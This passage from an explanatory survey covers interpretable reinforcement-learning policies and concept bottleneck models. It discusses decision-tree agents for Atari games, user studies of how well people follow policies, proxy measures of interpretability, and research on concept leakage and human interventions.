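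When the researchers read the tree of a Pong player, they found that the player chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, with a short delay. The researchers recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play, and found a correlation of 0.996. The opponent's paddle was therefore an almost perfect substitute for the ball, and perhaps easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

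Delfosse and colleagues tested this reading by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and ordinary networks that learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. The researchers had also produced importance maps for the pixel-based networks, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect the action. These maps looked sensible because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, but they couldn't show *how* the network used each object. The researchers found the fault in these uninterpretable networks after reading the SCoBot's tree.

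No agent had trained with the paddle missing, so the unfamiliar image may also explain part of the drop. A second variation avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it once it has returned the ball, so its position no longer indicates where the ball is. Agents that relied on the paddle failed there too.

The readable agent had the same fault as the unreadable ones, but its readability made the repair simple. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play with or without a visible opponent.

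Repairs can go wrong even when every concept has a name. In a skiing game, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers added a reward for speed, which got it moving again.

### Editing one line of a program

Removing an object from the list meant training a new agent. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with INTERPRETER, a method that distils a neural network into a decision tree and writes the tree as a short Python program of nested "if" statements. The tree can test single features or the difference between two features, such as the player's height minus the ball's. An ordinary tree would need many separate tests to approximate that comparison.

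INTERPRETER's program for Pong had six conditions, one of which used the opponent's vertical position. The researchers replaced *Enemy.y* with *Ball.y* in that condition. Without retraining, the program played the original game as well as before and no longer lost points when the opponent stood still.

They made a larger change in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies and picks up divers. According to the manual, players should rescue divers, but the agent earns its points by shooting and gets nothing for each diver it saves, so both the network and the program often failed to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Because the new line comes first, it overrides everything below it, including any rule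 for avoiding an enemy overhead. Whoever adds such a line has to judge whether that matters, just as the robot's owners have to judge whether "closed door: open it" needs exceptions.

The people who made these edits had built the system and already knew about the Pong shortcut from the SCoBot study. Their results show that an expert can repair such a program with one line of code, but not that an ordinary reader would have noticed anything wrong.

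Another of their programs has a condition that is easy to follow but hard to understand. The program reproduces an expert's rule for fertilizing maize, and it chose the same amounts as that rule in every test. Its first condition is whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. In Pong, the difference between two heights is a distance, but nitrogen minus days is not a quantity that farmers use. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on the right features, but this does not confirm that its conditions make sense.

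### Asking people to compute the action

Researchers test whether people other than the designers can follow a policy by giving them the policy and a situation and asking what the system will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test with 15 people, using the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each participant received a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of rules tried from the top down) and a small neural network, with five situations for each.

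Participants rated the tree and the list significantly easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished significantly faster with them. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable. When they showed participants the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

The analysis covers ratings and completion times but not whether the predictions were right, so participants may have answered quickly but incorrectly with the tree. The study also separated readability from performance. The decision list averaged 414 points out of 500 at balancing the pole, while the tree scored almost 500, but participants could not have learned from their task which controller was better.

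A later study from the same laboratory did mark the answers. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 34 people to use a tree, a written paragraph of similar rules, and a neural network to calculate how a simulated car would accelerate and change lanes. For each model, each person worked through three situations, which gave six answers to mark.

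The trees in this study end in small formulas. In an example from the same paper, a spacecraft is landing. If its left leg is off the ground, its horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and its angular velocity is above 0, the tree sets the engines by

$$\text{main} = 2.1\,\theta + 0.2, \qquad \text{side} = 9.8\,\theta - 0.5$$

where $\theta$ is the craft's angle. At an angle of 0.1, a reader who reaches this branch should answer 0.41 and 0.48.

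People calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's ($p < 0.05$). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network and rated both as more interpretable ($p < 0.001$). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or rated interpretability, so for rules of this size it made little difference whether people read a diagram or prose.

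Participants didn't improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt, and Paleja and colleagues suggest that they grew tired or that the first questions were easier because fewer cars were on the road. Scores were also slightly lower with a picture of the traffic than without it. The picture should have helped if participants were using the tree to understand how the car drives, so they may have only been doing the arithmetic.

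The main results also come from only part of the sample, because each person saw one of two roads and those results cover just one road. The trees were small, and Paleja and colleagues expect harder driving tasks to need larger ones, which ordinary users may struggle to interpret, although experts could still verify them or study one part at a time.

### Following a rule about nothing in particular

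The largest of these studies, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), showed 50 people a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them four questions about which action the tree would choose. It recorded their accuracy, response time, and trust on a five-point scale. It is also the hardest of the studies to learn from because it didn't compare the tree with another model, so it can't show that a tree is easier to follow than anything else.

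The tree tests 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and it doesn't mention ghosts, pellets or walls. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, which exceeds 0.81, so the reader takes the right branch. Feature 7 is 0, which is at most 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, and the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can find the right action this way without learning why Ms. Pac-Man moved. The researchers also had a language model put the path into words, but its explanation only repeats that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

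Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have lost their meaning and that the study covered one game and one tree. The questions may belong to a different version of the tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands, whereas the worked example uses other features and values below 21.

Even if people answer every question correctly, they show only that they understand the tree, which imitates a network. In a spacecraft-landing task from the same paper, one of the trees chose the same action as its network in 78% of states. A person who always predicted the tree correctly would still be wrong about the network in the other 22%. High agreement also doesn't ensure similar results. A simpler model based on logistic regression agreed with that network in only 73% of states but earned nearly twice the network's reward, while the tree earned less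 than half of it. A few wrong actions near the ground can affect the landing more than many wrong actions higher up. The differences between tree and network don't matter if the tree itself controls the system, as in the edited Pong program.

### Ratings of clarity and trust

Asking people how clear a policy seems is quicker than scoring their predictions. For INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to review Pong policies from four methods. The practitioners rated how well they could tell which inputs matter, how the policy uses each one, and whether it acts for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's program scored highest on all three, ahead of the SCoBots and two systems that use logical rules and equations.

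These ratings are opinions about understanding, from people who read code for a living, about a single simple game. In the driving study, ratings and accuracy pointed in the same direction, which is some reason to take ratings seriously. But the importance maps for Pong show how ratings could mislead. A viewer who saw that a network attended to the ball and both paddles could reasonably have trusted it and been wrong.

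Silva, Paleja, Qian and their colleagues only asked participants to work out what the policy would do in the situations they were given. A more demanding test would give people a policy with a known fault and count how many find it. Researchers could also ask what the Pong player will do when the opponent stands still, which someone who understood the tree could answer.

### Measuring without people

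Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers can't run one for each of thousands of policies. The INTERPRETER paper therefore also used a *proxy* for human effort that a computer can measure, the time a policy takes to choose an action. INTERPRETER's trees, written as Python programs, took 79 microseconds on average, and the neural networks took 466. But the same kind of tree took 236 microseconds when it ran in a standard machine-learning library. That tree would be no harder for a reader to follow, so a threefold difference in time can come entirely from the software.

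In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) deal with this by translating every policy into the same plain Python before measuring it, a step they call "unfolding". The translated programs carry out one operation at a time, without special routines that process many numbers at once, and all run on the same type of processor.

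Their example is a policy for Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. With $p$ for position and $v$ for velocity, the unfolded program calculates three scores:

$$y_0 = 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575$$
$$y_1 = -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.630$$
$$y_2 = -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054$$

The policy then pushes left if $y_0$ is the highest, does nothing if $y_1$ is, and pushes right if $y_2$ is. At position −0.5 with velocity 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. With velocity −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. A person would want to know this, but finding it takes some experimenting with the formulas.

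Kohler and colleagues use two measures, which correspond to two meanings of simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Time per action represents the effort of working out a single decision, and program size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

To test the method, they distilled existing networks into about 40,000 simpler policies. These were linear formulas like the one above, ordinary decision trees, trees that test combinations of features, and small neural networks. Before translation, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements regardless of size. A tree with 4 nodes would have been rated about as readable as one with 128, which contradicts earlier studies with people. After translation, larger policies scored worse, as expected.

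As further support, the researchers note that the measures agree with earlier user studies, which found, for example, that trees are easier to understand than equations. The researchers did not show any of the 40,000 policies to people, so it is unknown how well either measure predicts the number of mistakes a reader would make.

### When the measures disagree

Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. Both results are reasonable, because a tree uses only a few of its questions for any one decision while a network uses all of its weights.

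A tree with ten full levels contains 1,023 questions, but each decision uses only ten of them. A small network with eight inputs, two layers of four units and four outputs contains 76 numbers, and each decision uses all of them. Someone who wants to know why the robot opened a particular door will get the answer sooner from the tree. The network gives a reviewer far less to read if they have to read the entire policy before approving it, though they may not learn much from its 76 numbers.

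The INTERPRETER paper makes a similar point about VIPER, a widely used method that produces very deep trees. A person can trace any decision through such a tree but could not hold the whole tree in mind and predict what it will do. ReShap's trees may have the same problem, since its diagrams show only the top three levels of each tree, while the fidelity and reward figures come from the full trees.

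The difference between one decision and the whole policy is even greater for a library of patterns. If a library has 5,000 patterns with four conditions each, a person who has found the pattern that applies to a door can confirm it with four checks. Making sure that no other pattern also applies may take up to 20,000. If the patterns form an ordered list, the 3,000th counts only when none of the 2,999 before it fits. If the system combines patterns by weighted vote, as in the library of Jian and colleagues, the reader has to find every matching pattern and add up the weights. One readable pattern from such a library is therefore little evidence that the whole system is predictable.

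Neither measure depends on what the words mean. When the researchers changed *Enemy.y* to *Ball.y* in the Pong program, the number of steps stayed the same and the line became one character shorter, so the faulty and repaired programs score almost the same on both measures. Replacing every name with "feature 13" could improve the size score. The measures also can't detect leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe.

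### Do readable policies earn less reward?

Kohler and colleagues used their measures to test whether making a policy readable necessarily lowers its reward, and found that the answer depends on the task. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. A small network offered the best combination of reward and simplicity there, while a tree did in Pong. Trees matched the original networks most often across the Atari games they tried, and small networks did so most often in simple control tasks. This fits the results of Marton and colleagues, whose trees did well in grid worlds and badly in Lunar Lander.

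In Seaquest, where the description of the screen has 180 numbers, none of the simpler policies reached the target score. The number of values needed to describe a situation was also the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for program size. But the INTERPRETER team cut Seaquest's description from 172 numbers to 54 by removing every value that never changes, and their 64-node programs then scored about as well as the networks they imitated. Those networks came from a different training method, so the two results are not directly comparable, but part of the difficulty in Seaquest may come from how people chose to describe it.

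Kohler and colleagues write that a policy needs a minimum level of interpretability to solve Pong, and they suggest that simplicity may help a policy generalize. However, the original network also solved Pong, and it was more complex than any of its imitators. The more complex imitators that failed may therefore have done so more because of how they learned to imitate than because of their complexity.

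Paleja and colleagues' trees show the trade-off more directly, because the researchers could vary how many features the formula at the end of each branch may use. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine thrust, 200 points count as a successful landing. Trees with one feature per formula averaged 190 points, those with two averaged 258, and those with all eight averaged about 300. Adding a second feature raises the average above the success threshold and adds one term to each formula. Using all eight adds about 42 more points, but the reader then has to work through eight terms to get each engine setting.

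### Teaching a machine's concept to grandmasters

In all these tests, readers can see the rule. People who understand a concept can usually also apply it to new cases without looking anything up. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

AlphaZero's concepts have no names, so the researchers had to find them first. They looked for directions in the network's internal values that were linked to its plans, favouring directions that involve as few of those values as possible. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it contained information that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions in which it was especially prominent.

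Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then took part in three rounds. In the first, they chose moves in positions from three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they received new positions from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of positions:

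| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct afterwards, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth did so by a single position.

One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In a training position, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn to advance, then moved it to the good square. The pawn's advance left the black king more exposed, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile in one line. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept in the first round and two of four in the last.

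The grandmasters worked from examples without being given a rule, and even the researchers needed several sentences and diagrams to describe what the examples had in common. People can therefore learn something useful from an abstraction that nobody has written down as a pattern. With ReShap's tree, by contrast, people had an exact rule but could not tell what it was about.

It is less certain that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. After a dozen examples, a strong player may have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero, which would help with any concept. The new positions may also have been easier than the old ones, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. With so few positions, a small difference in difficulty could account for much of the gain.

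The scores may understate what the players learned, because in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. At least one player also failed to learn a concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. Before any teaching, this grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, but afterwards missed it in a new position.

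## When the named concepts are incomplete or carry hidden information

Researchers had to search AlphaZero's trained network for its concepts, but designers can also choose named concepts first and train a network to detect them in each input. A second part of the model makes the decision from the resulting concept values. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020 as the *concept bottleneck model*, and the SCoBots that play Atari games are one version of it. People can read the concept values, but they can rely on them only if the named concepts cover everything the decision needs and the values carry no other information.

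### From input to concepts to decision

Let $x$ be the input, such as a camera image. A concept predictor $g$ turns it into a list of values $\hat c$, one for each named concept, and a second function $f$ turns the list into a decision $\hat y$:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Suppose the robot's concepts are "door ahead", "closed" and "key in hand", and $g$ returns 0.98, 0.20 and 0.99 in a dim corridor. The second value is wrong because the door is closed. Given this low value, $f$ selects "walk on". A guard who notices the error can replace 0.20 with 1. The model then recomputes $f$, and the robot opens the door. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*. It changes one decision but not the trained model.

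Each training example needs labels for the correct decision and the correct value of every concept. Designers can train $g$ and $f$ separately, or jointly by minimizing a weighted sum of concept errors and decision errors. Joint training can adjust the predicted concept values to reduce decision errors.

Most of the evidence comes from image classification. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. Misclassifying one bird doesn't affect the next photograph, unlike a robot's wrong action, which changes the situation the robot faces next.

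### Robot arms and other sequential decisions

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral thesis, put a concept bottleneck into a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. Its concepts recorded mainly which objects were in the scene. After training on demonstrations of 90 tasks, the model got 91.9% of concept values right on average, although many objects were small or partly hidden. (For an object that is rarely present, always answering "absent" would also score well.)

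Balloch then changed the task and compared this agent with one that had the same architecture but no concept labels. The agent with labels adapted better when it had to grasp a different object, and when another object blocked or cleared its path. It did no better when only the starting position of the target object or the arm changed. The concepts named objects but not locations, so they helped only with changes they described.

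Balloch's bottleneck passed on a list of numbers for each concept instead of one value, and it included an extra "residual" concept for information the named concepts didn't cover, so it was not a strict bottleneck. The experiments are therefore evidence that labelled concepts can help an agent keep useful knowledge, but the named concepts may not account for everything that drives its actions.

In a sequential task, the harm from a missing concept depends on which states it leaves merged. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a set of concepts as a state abstraction that merges all states with the same concept values. In their example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and can step left, step right or stay. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and positions 2 and 4 give none. The concept "even position"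 separates the rewarded positions from the others, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent's average discounted return is 9.5. "Divisible by three" is just as readable but separates only position 3 from the rest. Position 1 then has the same description as 2 and 4, so the agent moves away from it despite the reward, and the average return falls to 9.1.

Their algorithm chooses a limited number of concepts from a larger bank so that the merged states have action values as similar as possible. The loss bound of Abel and colleagues then applies. The chosen sets matched or outperformed hand-picked ones. But the algorithm needs action values from an existing policy, and it can't choose a concept missing from the bank. *CDE* (2025) raises a related objection to SCoBots and similar agents, that concepts defined for one environment may not suit another.

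### What a score of 0.71 can mean

A set of concepts $C$ is *complete* if, once its values are known, the input $X$ adds no information about the right answer $Y$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes this as $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, where $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits $X$ adds about $Y$ when $C$ is already known. "Closed" and "key in hand" have the same values at all ten closed doors of building B, but the robot should open seven and leave three shut. These concepts are incomplete because the camera image also shows the alarm boxes, which adds 0.88 bits about the right action.

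A strict bottleneck passes on only yes or no for each concept, so it can't use those 0.88 bits and has to treat all ten doors alike.

A bottleneck that passes on scores between 0 and 1 can also encode a missing concept in small differences between scores. Suppose joint training leads $g$ to score "closed" as 0.70 at doors without an alarm and 0.71 at doors with one. Suppose also that $f$ sets the log-odds of opening the door to $1000\,(0.705 - s)$, where $s$ is the score. At 0.70 the log-odds are 5, so the robot opens the door with a probability of 99.3%. At 0.71 they are −5, and the probability is 0.7%. The robot acts correctly at nearly every door, though the bottleneck has no concept for alarms.

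The usual penalty for the concept error is $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the score, so scoring the seven safe doors at 0.70 instead of 0.71 raises the average concept penalty by about 0.01. The penalty for the decision falls from 0.61, the best possible without information about alarms, to 0.007. Training that minimizes the sum of the two penalties will therefore favour the hidden signal. The usual check on the concepts won't detect this signal, because both scores are above 0.5 and "closed" is true at all ten doors.

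A guard would read 0.71 as "probably closed" and have no reason to think of alarms. If the guard correctly confirms that a safe door is closed by changing 0.70 to 1, the decision gets worse, because the log-odds fall to −295 and the robot goes round. Researchers often replace a confirmed concept's score with a high value from the training data instead, such as the 95th percentile. Here that would be 0.71, and the robot would still go round.

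Researchers call this *leakage*, information that a concept's value carries but its name doesn't describe. In the example, the true value of "closed" provides 0 bits of information about the right action at these doors, while its score provides 0.88 bits. A score can also carry information about another named concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

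### Penalizing what the name does not explain

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from how people train concept bottleneck models. Training requires each internal value $z_j$ to predict its concept $c_j$, but not to exclude other information. $z_j$ could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the requirement.

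The remedy adds the reverse requirement, that the concept must also predict the value $z_j$. Training therefore also minimizes $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information $z_j$ carries about the input beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty amounts to the squared distance between $z_j$ and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $z_j$. If $z_j$ has to be close to 3 for every closed door, the noise hides a tiny difference between doors with and without alarms.

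Almudévar and colleagues tested this on images labeled with additional properties, withholding those labels from the models. They measured how much the models' internal values reduced uncertainty about the withheld, task-relevant properties, beyond what the named concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
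|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal species) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

All the models identified the concepts in the artificial images perfectly, so misread concepts can't explain the fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. Most of the ordinary model's accuracy on those images depended on information outside the named concepts. In the photographs, the penalty removed much less of this information, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult when images vary a lot.

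The paper's title slightly overstates the case. On Shapes3D, a network without concept labels held 45.5% of the hidden information, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary bottleneck, so training on concepts did remove some of it, though ordinary bottleneck training doesn't guarantee this. The ordinary bottleneck also retained information that was useless for the task, including enough to remove 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D.

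Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary bottlenecks, much as confirming "closed" did for the robot. Models with a mild or medium penalty responded best to corrections. With the mild penalty, accuracy on the bird photographs was 78.3%, slightly higher than without it.

### A test in which the missing concept is known

With photographs, researchers rarely know exactly which concepts are missing. Skirzyński and colleagues solved this by generating pictures of fictional robots, which a model has to classify as "Glorps" or "Drents". They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from body parts such as the head, the knees and the feet. Feet are either flat or pointy, and each shape has five subtypes.

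The training pictures contained only six of the ten foot subtypes. The *complete* concept set included the general concept of foot shape. The *discovered* set replaced it with six concepts for the subtypes seen in training, as might happen if people listed what they saw in a limited sample. When one of the other four subtypes appears, all six concepts are false, and the set doesn't record whether the foot is flat or pointy. For one of the remaining three sets, CLIP, a model that compares images with text, labelled the discovered concepts. For another, CLIP ranked single words to choose the concepts. A language model wrote the concepts in the third.

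Besides the ordinary bottleneck, the researchers tested three designs that can pass on more information than the values of the named concepts. CEM represents each concept as a list of numbers, ProbCBM as a probability distribution, and ECBM trains concept detection and classification together on a shared encoding of the image. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the researchers replaced all uncertain concepts with their true values. An opaque network reached 88% accuracy.

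| Concept set | Ordinary | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
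| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

Every bottleneck outperformed the opaque network when it had the complete set of concepts and corrections, but none did with the discovered set. With the discovered set, the ordinary bottleneck correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, even after every correction, compared with 92% of the others. The figures with the complete set were 91% and 93%.

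The three other designs could in principle have used the foot shape without a name for it, and the researchers traced why each failed. CEM's numbers contained the information, since a simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the foot shape from them with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, so what CEM learned from the familiar subtypes didn't enable it to use the information for new ones. A channel that carries the missing property does little for transfer if the rest of the model can't use it in the new scene.

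In ProbCBM, the corrections caused the problem. A correction replaces numbers derived from the image with a learned list of numbers that stands for "present" or "absent". For concepts that the model couldn't detect, the two lists were nearly identical, so a correction discarded information derived from the image and added almost none. In ECBM, learning the incomplete concepts damaged the encoding that classification also depended on. ECBM was 8 percentage points more accurate when retrained without the concepts.

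The software-made sets allow a direct test for leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding left every answer unchanged but removed the finer differences between scores, and accuracy dropped about as much as it did with the true values. The models had evidently relied on differences as small as that between 0.70 and 0.71. CEM's accuracy hardly changed in the last three rows of the table, but this is partly because only about 5% of the robots received a correction.

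The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each got about 80% of the concepts right, but with the complete and discovered sets, the expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's produced only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on whether a robot had knees, the concept that the bottleneck most often got wrong.

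A second task in the benchmark shows how well a bottleneck can work when no concepts are missing. The models had to decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. They could decline to answer but had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided. With legible handwriting, the ordinary bottleneck decided 80% of the boards and an opaque network decided 3%. At low resolution, the bottleneck decided 59%. Each concept was only slightly harder to detect, but the share of boards with at least one misread concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

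### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and few people will use an inaccurate model. In one experiment on bird photographs, with a list of only 22 concepts, a strict model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values classified 73.3% correctly and identified the concepts almost as well.

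The second model also responded to corrections, because its training added a penalty for classification errors that remain when all concepts have their true values. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights were also among the strict model's five largest, about the same overlap as between two strict models. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the two use the concepts similarly. However, 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so the comparison doesn't show how often the unnamed values determine the answer.

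Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part must contain everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and each concept's own contribution must be in the part that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga also noted that these conditions aren't enough to make corrections safe, because the result depends on how $f$ uses the values. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, later proved that a correct intervention can increase the expected error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

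To see the cause, suppose the robot's detector always reports open doors as closed and closed doors as open in dim light, and an unnamed value records how dark it is. The decision part can learn to reverse the concept in the dark, so the robot acts correctly. But if the guard corrects "not closed" to "closed", the unnamed value stays the same, so the decision part reverses the corrected concept too and the robot walks into the door.

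In practice, people correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts, following 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. The researchers then added a penalty for each individual correction that increases the error. This reduced the share to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small even before the new penalty, and much smaller than the theorem allows. Harm was greater when the concepts left more of the task unexplained.

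### Side channels, distillation and residual concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 unnamed values are a *side channel*, a route by which information reaches the decision without passing through the concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something unrelated to the input. The score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same. (For a test on 1,000 inputs, the paper gives a margin of error of two percentage points, but its formula gives about four.) Designers can also penalize changes in prediction during training. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and the penalty reduced that reliance and made corrections more effective.

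The measure doesn't detect leakage inside the concepts, so a robot that used 0.71 as a sign of an alarm could score 100%. Debot and Marra also note that a model may need a side channel even when its concepts are complete. For example, a door might open only when exactly one of two switches is up. The concepts "left switch up" and "right switch up" are all the robot needs, but a readable rule that only adds up weighted concepts can't express "exactly one", so the model needs the side channel to compensate.

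*Distillation* from an opaque teacher avoids unnamed channels. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), the final layer learns to match both the correct labels and the scores of a classifier that works directly on the image features. The paper first addresses a flaw in many recent bottlenecks. If the steps from features to concepts and from concepts to answer are both linear, they combine into a single linear step, $W_f W_c = W$, and the choice of concepts makes almost no difference. Such models scored over 85% on a set of 100 image classes even when the "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs".

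Tapli and colleagues inserted a nonlinear step between the features and the concepts. Accuracy with meaningless concepts then fell by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%. This is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so scores can carry a lot of information about the answer regardless of how they are labeled. Distillation changes only the final layer and can't add information to the scores, but it may train that layer to use information the scores already leak. The researchers say this still needs investigation.

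*Residual concepts* are unnamed values that change when someone corrects a named one. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe named and residual values by a joint normal distribution, which includes how strongly they vary together. With one value of each kind, a correction that changes the named value by $\Delta$ shifts the expected residual by

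$$\frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance of the named value}} \times \Delta$$

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, a correction that adds 2 raises the residual by 1. An ordinary side channel would not change, which is how the guard's correction went wrong in the dark corridor. But if the covariance is close to zero, the residual barely changes either.

The accuracies below were all measured before any corrections. The baseline is a strict bottleneck, except for distillation, where it is the same bottleneck without a teacher.

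| Remedy | Images | Baseline | With remedy | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Tapli and colleagues) | ImageNet100, 100 classes | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Distillation | Places365, types of places | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| Residual concepts (Marcou and colleagues) | Birds, 22 concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| Residual concepts | Animals, 9 concepts | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

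With distillation, every input to the decision has a name, but distillation closed only about a third of the gap to the opaque model in one test and an eighth in the other. Residual concepts closed nearly all of the gap or more, but they add values that nobody can read. In building B, residual concepts might let the robot avoid alarmed doors, but the guard would still see "closed" and "key in hand" at all ten doors and couldn't predict from those labels which doors the robot would open.

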